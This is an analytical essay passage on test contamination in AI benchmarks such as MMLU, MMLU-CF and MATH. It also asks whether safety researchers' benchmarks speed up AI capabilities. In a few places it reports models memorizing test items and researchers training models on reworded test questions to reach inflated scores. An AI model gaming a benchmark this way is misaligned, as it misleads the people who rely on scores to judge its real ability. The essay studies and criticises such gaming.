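Contamination means that test questions or answers were in a model's training data, which can make its score overstate its ability. MMLU was at risk of contamination from the start because its questions came from public websites.

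Hendrycks and colleagues looked for contamination in GPT-3 by measuring the probability it assigned to the questions' text. A language model assigns high probability to text it has memorized. If GPT-3 had memorized the questions and answers for some subjects, it should have assigned those questions unusually high probability and also answered them unusually well, so probability and accuracy should have been correlated across the 57 subjects.

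GPT-3 tended to do worse in the subjects whose questions it found more predictable. The correlation between predictability and accuracy was −0.43 without solved examples in the prompt and −0.56 with them, on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 had not memorized the exact questions. They added that most of the questions came from documents or websites that print the answers on a separate page.

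This is good evidence that GPT-3 had not memorized whole subjects, but the test could easily miss scattered memorized questions. Each subject is a single data point, averaged over at least 100 questions. Suppose GPT-3 had memorized 5 questions out of 100 in a subject where it otherwise scored 40%. Its score would rise by 3 points, to 43%, and the average predictability of the questions would hardly change. Differences between subjects could completely hide such an effect. Mathematics questions, for example, may use stock phrases that are easy to predict and still be hard to answer. Comparing questions within the same subject would have been a more sensitive test.

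Leaked questions do not always raise scores. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) compared how Meta's early LLaMA models did on clean and leaked MMLU questions. The 13-billion-parameter model correctly answered 46.5% of the clean questions and 46.9% of those that had leaked with their answers. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 34.3% on the clean questions and 32.2% on the leaked ones. A small model may not memorize a question that appears only once among billions of sentences in its training data.

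In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), researchers deliberately trained models on reworded test questions, and the models reached GPT-4's level on MMLU. Rewording makes such cheating harder to catch, because the usual check looks for identical strings of words. That check can also wrongly flag different questions that have similar lists of options.

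### Hendrycks's defence of MMLU

In his 2024 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Hendrycks gave two reasons to doubt that models had memorized MMLU. He said that if they had, their scores would be higher and more uniform across subjects. Instead, he said, the subjects that had been hard for models two years earlier, such as professional law, were still the hard ones.

Both arguments count against the idea that models had memorized the whole test. A model that had done so would score close to 100%, because it would reproduce even the wrong official answers, and the best models then scored about 86–92%. But neither argument rules out partial memorization. Suppose a model has memorized 20% of the questions in every subject and answers the rest with its real ability. Its score in a subject where it would otherwise get 50% rises to 60% (20 points from memory, plus half of the remaining 80),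 while a score of 90% rises to 92%. The first subject still looks harder, and the gap narrows only from 40 points to 32.

The order of the subjects stays the same at any level of memorization short of 100%, provided that the model has memorized about the same share of each. With half the questions memorized, the model would score 75% and 95% in the two subjects. The narrower gap could in principle reveal the memorization, but only to someone who already knew the model's real ability in each subject, which is what the test is supposed to measure.

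Hendrycks also cited an experiment in which the company Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a new version of the popular school arithmetic test GSM8K, to see whether models did worse on fresh questions. He said it exposed a problem in a few models, but most were fine and the leading laboratories did not seem to have the problem. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-CF*, write that GSM1k revealed significant drops and evidence of memorization in many models. The two accounts differ mainly in emphasis, since many models can do worse while the leading ones do not. GSM1k tests arithmetic, so it is only indirect evidence about MMLU.

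### Altered and new MMLU questions

A model may do worse on an altered test because it memorized the original. It may also be brittle, meaning that changes a person would hardly notice cause it to make mistakes. Or the new questions may be harder. Experiments with altered questions are useful to the extent that they can distinguish these explanations.

The "CF" in MMLU-CF stands for "contamination-free". To build the benchmark, Zhao and colleagues extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from public web pages and narrowed them down to 20,000. They published half and kept the other half secret. If models start to do better on the published half than on the secret half, the published questions have probably leaked into training data. Before publication, the difference was below one percentage point for nearly all of the more than 40 models tested.

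OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on MMLU-CF. The researchers also tested it at each stage of altering the new questions, which makes it possible to break down the drop:

| Version | GPT-4o's score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.0% | – |
| New questions, unaltered | 79.8% | −8.2 |
| Reworded | 78.6% | −1.2 |
| Options also shuffled | 77.9% | −0.7 |
| "None of the other choices" also added | 73.4% | −4.5 |

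More than half of the drop came from switching to new questions, before any were altered. Memorized MMLU questions could explain some of that, but the researchers had also deliberately chosen harder questions for the new set. They had GPT-4o rate the difficulty of MMLU's questions from 0 to 9, found that nearly a third were below 4, and centred their own selection on 6. MMLU-CF also has a different mix of subjects. Its largest is computer science, on which GPT-4o scored only 55.5%.

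Rewording and shuffling leave the difficulty about the same, and together they lowered GPT-4o's score by only 1.9 points. The researchers report that their changes lowered its score more on the original MMLU than on the new questions. This comparison is better evidence of contamination than the headline drop of 14.6 points, because the researchers made the same changes to both tests.

MMLU-CF probably has label errors of its own, because AI models rather than people checked its questions. One published sample question is about the advantages of electron beam welding. The options are absence of porosity, clean welds, less distortion, and "all of these", but the official answer is clean welds.

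The last alteration, adding "None of the other choices", changes the task. In about half of the questions, the researchers replaced one of the four options, chosen at random, with this one, so the right answer was removed from about one question in eight. If that eighth of the questions accounts for the whole 4.5-point loss, GPT-4o's accuracy on them fell by around 36 points.

*None of the Others* (2025) describes an experiment built around this effect. Researchers replaced the right answer with an option such as "None of the others", so a model had to reject every other option instead of recognizing the right answer. Scores fell by an average of 57% on MMLU and by 50% on a set of Spanish university exam questions that had never been public.

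The researchers interpret the larger fall on MMLU as a sign of contamination, and they may be right. The fall on the private exam is more striking, because if the models had never seen those questions, memorization cannot explain why they lost half of their score. Most of the effect must have another cause, such as brittleness or the extra difficulty of ruling out every option. Contamination could explain only the gap of 7 percentage points between the two tests, and other differences between the tests may also contribute to that gap.

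A cleaner design compares a model known to be contaminated with one that is not. In *Inference-Time Decontamination* (2024), researchers gave the same rewritten questions to the open model Llama 2 and to a contaminated version of it. Rewriting lowered the contaminated model's score but hardly changed the original's, so the drop came from memorization and not from harder wording. Outsiders can't repeat this with a commercial model because they have no uncontaminated copy for comparison.

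The more recent *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that a search for leaked copies of 513 MMLU questions found 13.8% of them contaminated. The researchers estimated that the contamination raised accuracy by 3 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the category, which is more than the gap of about two points between the leading models of early 2024. They also reworded 100 questions to refer to their subjects indirectly, and the scores of six models fell by an average of 7 points overall and 19.8 points in law and ethics.

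The averages are more reliable than the results for single subjects, because the 513 questions come to only nine per subject. The study's highest contamination rate, 66.7% in philosophy, probably means six questions out of nine. An indirect question can also be harder than the original for someone who has seen neither. A third method, in which models tried to fill in hidden parts of the questions, flagged an average of 72.5% of the questions, more than five times the share the search found. The models may have filled in some of these parts from knowledge of the subject, since a person who knows the topic can often guess a missing option.

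### Altered and incomplete MATH problems

The 2025 benchmark MATH-Perturb was designed to detect whether models have memorized methods, as opposed to answers. It contains two altered versions of problems from MATH's hardest level. The original method still works on one version, but a small change to the wording makes it fail on the other. On the second version, strong reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-mini lost roughly 13 to 16 points. Some of them applied the original method even though it no longer worked. Part of the drop, however, occurred because the changed problems often need more difficult solutions.

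Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty by leaving problems from MATH-500 unaltered but showing models only the first 60% of the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reproduced the rest word for word more than half the time and gave the right final answer about as often. A Llama model of similar size completed fewer than 4% of the problems. When tested on problems published after its release, Qwen completed none.

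Neither brittleness nor difficulty can explain this result, because a half-written problem can end in many ways and a model that has never seen the original will rarely produce its exact words and numbers. Qwen's failure on newer problems also shows that it is not simply good at guessing how problems end. The experiment does not measure how many points memorization added to Qwen's score on the full problems, since Qwen might have solved many of them anyway. But MATH-500 is a poor guide to how well this model handles problems it has never seen.

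## Do benchmarks built by safety researchers speed up AI capabilities?

Companies use benchmark scores to decide how to train their AI, so publishing a good benchmark may help them build more capable models. Most academics welcome this, but it is awkward for Hendrycks, who has argued since 2022 that safety research should avoid raising general capabilities.

### The rule against capabilities externalities

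*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses the term "capabilities externality" for a rise in general capabilities that is a side effect of work meant to improve safety. Suppose two training methods each raise a model's score on an honesty test from 60% to 70%. The first leaves the model's MMLU score at 65% and the second raises it to 75%, so only the second has a capabilities externality.

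The second method's overall effect on safety is harder to judge. A more intelligent model may make fewer dangerous mistakes, but it can also do more harm if someone misuses it or loses control of it. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore advised safety researchers to measure both effects and improve the balance between them. They also called this balance the safety-capabilities ratio, but gave no formula for it. As a further precaution, they suggested that safety research aim to avoid externalities altogether.

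Hendrycks and Mazeika's main example was anomaly detection, which means detecting inputs unlike a model's training data. Image classifiers tend to get better at this as they get better at recognizing ordinary images, so simply training a better classifier can raise the safety score. The two researchers recommended methods that improve anomaly detection with little change in accuracy on ordinary images.

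The ratio and the stricter rule can lead to different decisions. In an online debate among safety researchers, a defender of the stricter rule argued that it is the better guide in practice. Researchers face uncertainty, competitive pressure and large incentives to make models more capable, the defender argued, and a rule to avoid measurable externalities leaves them less room to deceive themselves.

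A critic replied that they would prefer a project that produces ten units of safety and one of capabilities to a project that produces one unit of safety and no capabilities. The preferred project produces nine more units of safety, so it is better whenever a unit of capabilities does less harm than nine units of safety do good.

Nobody has measured X, and researchers who want to make models more capable could easily underestimate it. This is a reasonable argument for a simple rule, but following the rule could mean giving up some very useful safety work.

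### Applying the rule to benchmarks

The definition covers methods for changing models. Publishing MMLU did not change any model, so researchers can't check for an externality by comparing a model's scores before and after. Any effect on capabilities depends on how other people used the benchmark. The four benchmarks also came out before Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed the rule, so Humanity's Last Exam, which came later, is a better test of whether Hendrycks has followed his own advice.

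Hendrycks believes that benchmarks influence research. He and Mazeika wrote that good ones "spur large community research efforts", and they recommended building them to advance safety. The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, which Hendrycks wrote with Thomas Woodside, explains how to attract researchers to a benchmark. Early scores should be low, so that people see room for improvement. The test should be large enough to detect a gain of one percentage point and produce a single overall number. Its makers should also show that a new method can already beat a simple one.

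The first models tested on MATH scored below 7% on its 5,000 test problems, and Hendrycks and colleagues showed that training on AMPS, their collection of exercises, improved the results. If low scores and a demonstrated way to raise them draw researchers to a neglected safety problem, they should also draw some to mathematics. The effect may be smaller for mathematics, however, because many researchers and companies were already trying to make language models more capable.

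The papers that introduced the benchmarks gave different reasons for building them. The MATH paper openly invited other researchers to improve a general capability. It called on them to develop better algorithms, and said that solving MATH would be "of profound practical and intellectual significance". The APPS paper put more emphasis on monitoring progress. Hendrycks and colleagues expected APPS to help predict how well future models would program, and warned that such models could help people write malicious code and might one day automate jobs.

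### Training data in MATH and APPS

MATH and APPS could also have advanced capabilities directly, because their makers published training material with them. AMPS, the training set published with MATH, contains 23 gigabytes of mathematics problems and solutions, more than the 16 gigabytes of ordinary text used to train BERT. GPT-2 scored 6.9% on MATH when Hendrycks and colleagues included the benchmark's worked solutions in its training, and 6.3% when they trained it on the final answers alone.

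APPS includes 232,421 programs written by people. The smallest GPT-2 model, with 0.1 billion parameters, solved 20 of the 5,000 test problems after training on the APPS training set and 30 gigabytes of other Python code. GPT-3, which is more than a thousand times larger but was not fine-tuned, solved three of them.

These results show that the training material raised scores on the matching tests, but not how much it improved the models' general ability or how widely companies used it. The clearest case of a leading company using MATH to develop a new method is OpenAI's 2023 study of step-by-step checking, which used MATH problems to train the model that judged solutions.

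However, Google's Minerva had already made the first big jump on MATH after extra training on web pages and scientific papers. Companies therefore had other good sources of mathematical text.

This concern hardly applies to MMLU or CUAD. MMLU has no large training set. CUAD has one, but reviewing contracts is a specialized skill, and AI companies have shown little interest in reporting CUAD scores.

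### Benchmarks as targets for developers

Even a benchmark without a training set can guide development through hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing a model or its training to raise its score on a chosen benchmark. For example, a company might train two small models on different mixtures of text, keep the mixture that produces the higher MMLU score, and try further variations. In the RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture for people learning to train language models, Nathan Lambert says that benchmark numbers determine every training decision in the course, including the data mixture and which version to release.

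Companies also use scores for publicity. After Google announced that Gemini had outperformed human experts on MMLU, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, boasted that its latest Llama model "is already around 82 MMLU", according to The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024). Critics on AI safety forums argue that such contests intensify the race between companies and help them attract investment. Some add that safety researchers could do more useful work and leave capability tests to others.

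But a higher score does not always mean a more capable model. Experts told The Markup that tests like MMLU reveal little about which questions an AI product can answer reliably. Optimizing a model for MMLU might broaden its knowledge, or it might only make it better at four-option exam questions. Some of the gains may also come from contamination, where test questions appear in the training data. To the extent that companies raise scores without making models more capable, they waste effort and the benchmarks don't speed up progress.

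Developers may also choose benchmarks that suit what they are already trying to do, in which case the benchmarks follow capabilities work rather than drive it. RLHF Book describes popular benchmarks as a reflection of how developers train models at the time. Tests of basic knowledge were popular in 2022 and 2023, when companies were building chatbots, and tests of hard mathematics and coding became popular from 2024, when companies were training models to reason. Both explanations could be partly right, since a company might choose MATH because it wants better reasoning and then improve faster because it has a good test.

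No published study appears to isolate the effect of any of the four benchmarks on AI progress. Such a study could compare MMLU's 57 subjects with similar subjects that MMLU leaves out, and check whether models began to improve faster on the included ones after 2020. Faster improvement on those subjects would suggest that developers had aimed at MMLU, but the comparison would not detect a speedup that MMLU caused equally in all subjects.

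### Whether developers would have built their own tests

Defenders of capability benchmarks often argue that companies have their own internal tests and would have built any others they needed. In 2021, the year MATH and APPS appeared, OpenAI released two tests of its own, GSM8K for arithmetic and HumanEval for programming. OpenAI and DeepMind tested some of their early programming models on APPS, but the main benchmark tables for GPT-4 and Gemini used HumanEval instead, so it's hard to argue that the companies needed APPS as a target.

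In a later example, OpenAI sponsored the FrontierMath benchmark and then commissioned harder problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Critics pointed out that a company can benefit from problems without training on them, such as by using them to choose between versions of a model. Others replied that OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write its own test with little delay.

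FrontierMath gives some support to both sides. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, which suggests that it would have obtained such a test anyway, but also that it found the test valuable, whether for development or publicity.

If a company would eventually have built a substitute for a benchmark, the benchmark can speed up progress only until the substitute would have appeared. Nobody knows the size of any speedup from MATH, or how long an equally good test would have taken to appear. But suppose MATH made progress in mathematical reasoning 5% faster, and the substitute would have appeared six months later. The total gain would be 5% of six months, or about nine days. With a gap of three years, it would be almost eight weeks.

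According to the Center for AI Safety guide, most of the intellectual difficulty in making a benchmark is finding an idea that works, and the data collection that follows is mostly routine. Students collected MMLU's questions from free websites, so a company could have copied the benchmark quickly once it existed, but might have taken much longer to think of it.

### Measuring externalities with MMLU and MATH

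Researchers also need tests of general capabilities to follow Hendrycks's rule, because they can't otherwise tell whether a safety method has an externality. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues, applied the same idea to safety benchmarks. The term means presenting gains in general capabilities as progress in safety, which is easy if a safety benchmark mostly measures how capable a model is.

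The researchers first gave each model a single capabilities score, based on 12 tests that included MMLU and MATH. To calculate it, they rescaled the results so that every test had the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. This combination captured 70.8% of the variation among 26 chat models. Mixtral 8x22B, a large open model, scored 4.85, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

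Next, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark. This measure compares the order in which two tests rank the models. It is 100% if the order is the same and −100% if it is reversed. If two tests rank five models identically except for one pair of neighbours, the correlation is 90%. Ren and colleagues also calculated the correlation with the amount of computing used to train the models:

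| Test | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena both measure how well a model's answers match human preferences, which some researchers treat as a measure of alignment. In MT-Bench, language models grade the answers to 80 conversational questions. In Chatbot Arena, people compare two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. For comparison, the average correlation between two of the capability tests was 67.5%, and the researchers counted any correlation below 40% as low.

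The result for MT-Bench is good evidence that it mostly tracks general capabilities. The figure for Chatbot Arena is less certain, because even with scores for all 26 models, a correlation of 62.1% has a margin of error from about 30% to 80%. Ren and colleagues also pointed out that a low correlation does not make a safety benchmark good, since a test can be unrelated to capabilities and still measure nothing important.

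*Safetywashing* therefore gives safety researchers a reason to want capability benchmarks, but not necessarily MMLU or MATH. The capability tests rank models so similarly that the other ten would probably produce a similar order without those two. This overlap also weakens the case that developers needed either benchmark. The study compares finished models, so it doesn't show whether benchmarks speed up progress.

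### Informing people outside the companies

A broader defence is that capability tests help governments, forecasters and the public understand how fast AI is improving. The safety researcher Paul Christiano made this case in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He helped set up ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities. He argued that developers take too few precautions when they underestimate their models, and that evidence of dangerous abilities is a major reason for governments to act.

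Christiano accepted that better tests can lead to more investment and more effective research. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster progress. He argued that people who work with language models already know roughly what the models can do, so published results mostly inform outsiders.

He also estimated that speeding up AI by one day through better language-model agents (systems that use a model to carry out tasks in many steps) would slow it by half a day later, because developers would have used up some of the easy improvements. He guessed that a day of safety research is worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful. On these figures, the half-day of safety research time gained later makes up for the day lost now.

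This result depends heavily on the estimates. Christiano thought the time regained could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.9 days. At 0.2 days, the later gain would be worth only 0.4 of a day. His half-day estimate was also specific to agents, which had received little investment, and he expected less time to be regained in areas that had already received plenty.

MMLU and MATH informed outsiders about AI progress. Forecasters publicly predicted scores on both, and the results showed that they and AI experts had underestimated progress. It is less clear whether this changed any policy. Some AI safety campaigners say that test results do not influence lawmakers, who have few precedents for judging them. Supporters of testing reply that laws need measurable thresholds, and that experts need the information even if politicians ignore it.

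The balance also depends on what a test measures. In an online discussion of Humanity's Last Exam, safety researchers were less worried about tests of knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. AI companies have little commercial reason to raise those scores, and can use the tests to find out what their models should not reveal. Humanity's Last Exam covers academic knowledge in general, so companies have strong reasons to want high scores on it. Keeping the questions private would prevent companies from training on them, but not from competing over the published scores.

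### How large the effect could be

Hendrycks's own explanation of AI progress implies that benchmarks contribute little to it. In a 2024 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he said that most progress comes from computing power and data, and that companies have few important secrets. He and his colleagues had compared various open models' benchmark scores with the computing used to train them, and found a correlation of roughly 95%.

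That correlation does not rule out a substantial effect. If a benchmark helped all developers equally, every model would improve and the correlation would stay the same. Benchmarks may also lead companies to buy more computing power, because good scores can persuade investors that more spending will pay off. They can also show developers the value of more data, as when Chinchilla scored higher than the much larger Gopher on MMLU.

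The defender of the strict rule on externalities argued that one safety project, InstructGPT, had already sped up AI considerably. OpenAI's alignment team had trained models to follow instructions, which in the defender's view brought forward ChatGPT and the billions of dollars of investment that followed. The critic attributed the excitement about ChatGPT mainly to how OpenAI released it, and noted that Anthropic had trained a similar system earlier without publicizing it. The critic also guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored externalities completely, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Even 10% more people working directly on capabilities might add only about 3%, in the critic's view, because researchers get in each other's way and computing power limits what they can do.

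If the 1% limit is correct, it applies to MMLU too, since one project can't speed up progress more than all of them combined (unless others slow it down). But the guess is based on the number of researchers and their typical contribution, and MMLU is far from typical. The Center for AI Safety guide describes the influence of benchmarks as extremely uneven, because researchers tend to choose tests that others already use.

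An estimate based on typical safety work can't show that MMLU's effect on AI progress was small. Suppose that 999 safety projects together speed up progress by 0.5% and one famous benchmark speeds it up by 2%. Someone who estimated the total from a few ordinary projects would get about 0.5%, when the true figure is 2.5%. Showing that MMLU's effect was small would require evidence about how developers used it, and AI companies hold most of that evidence.
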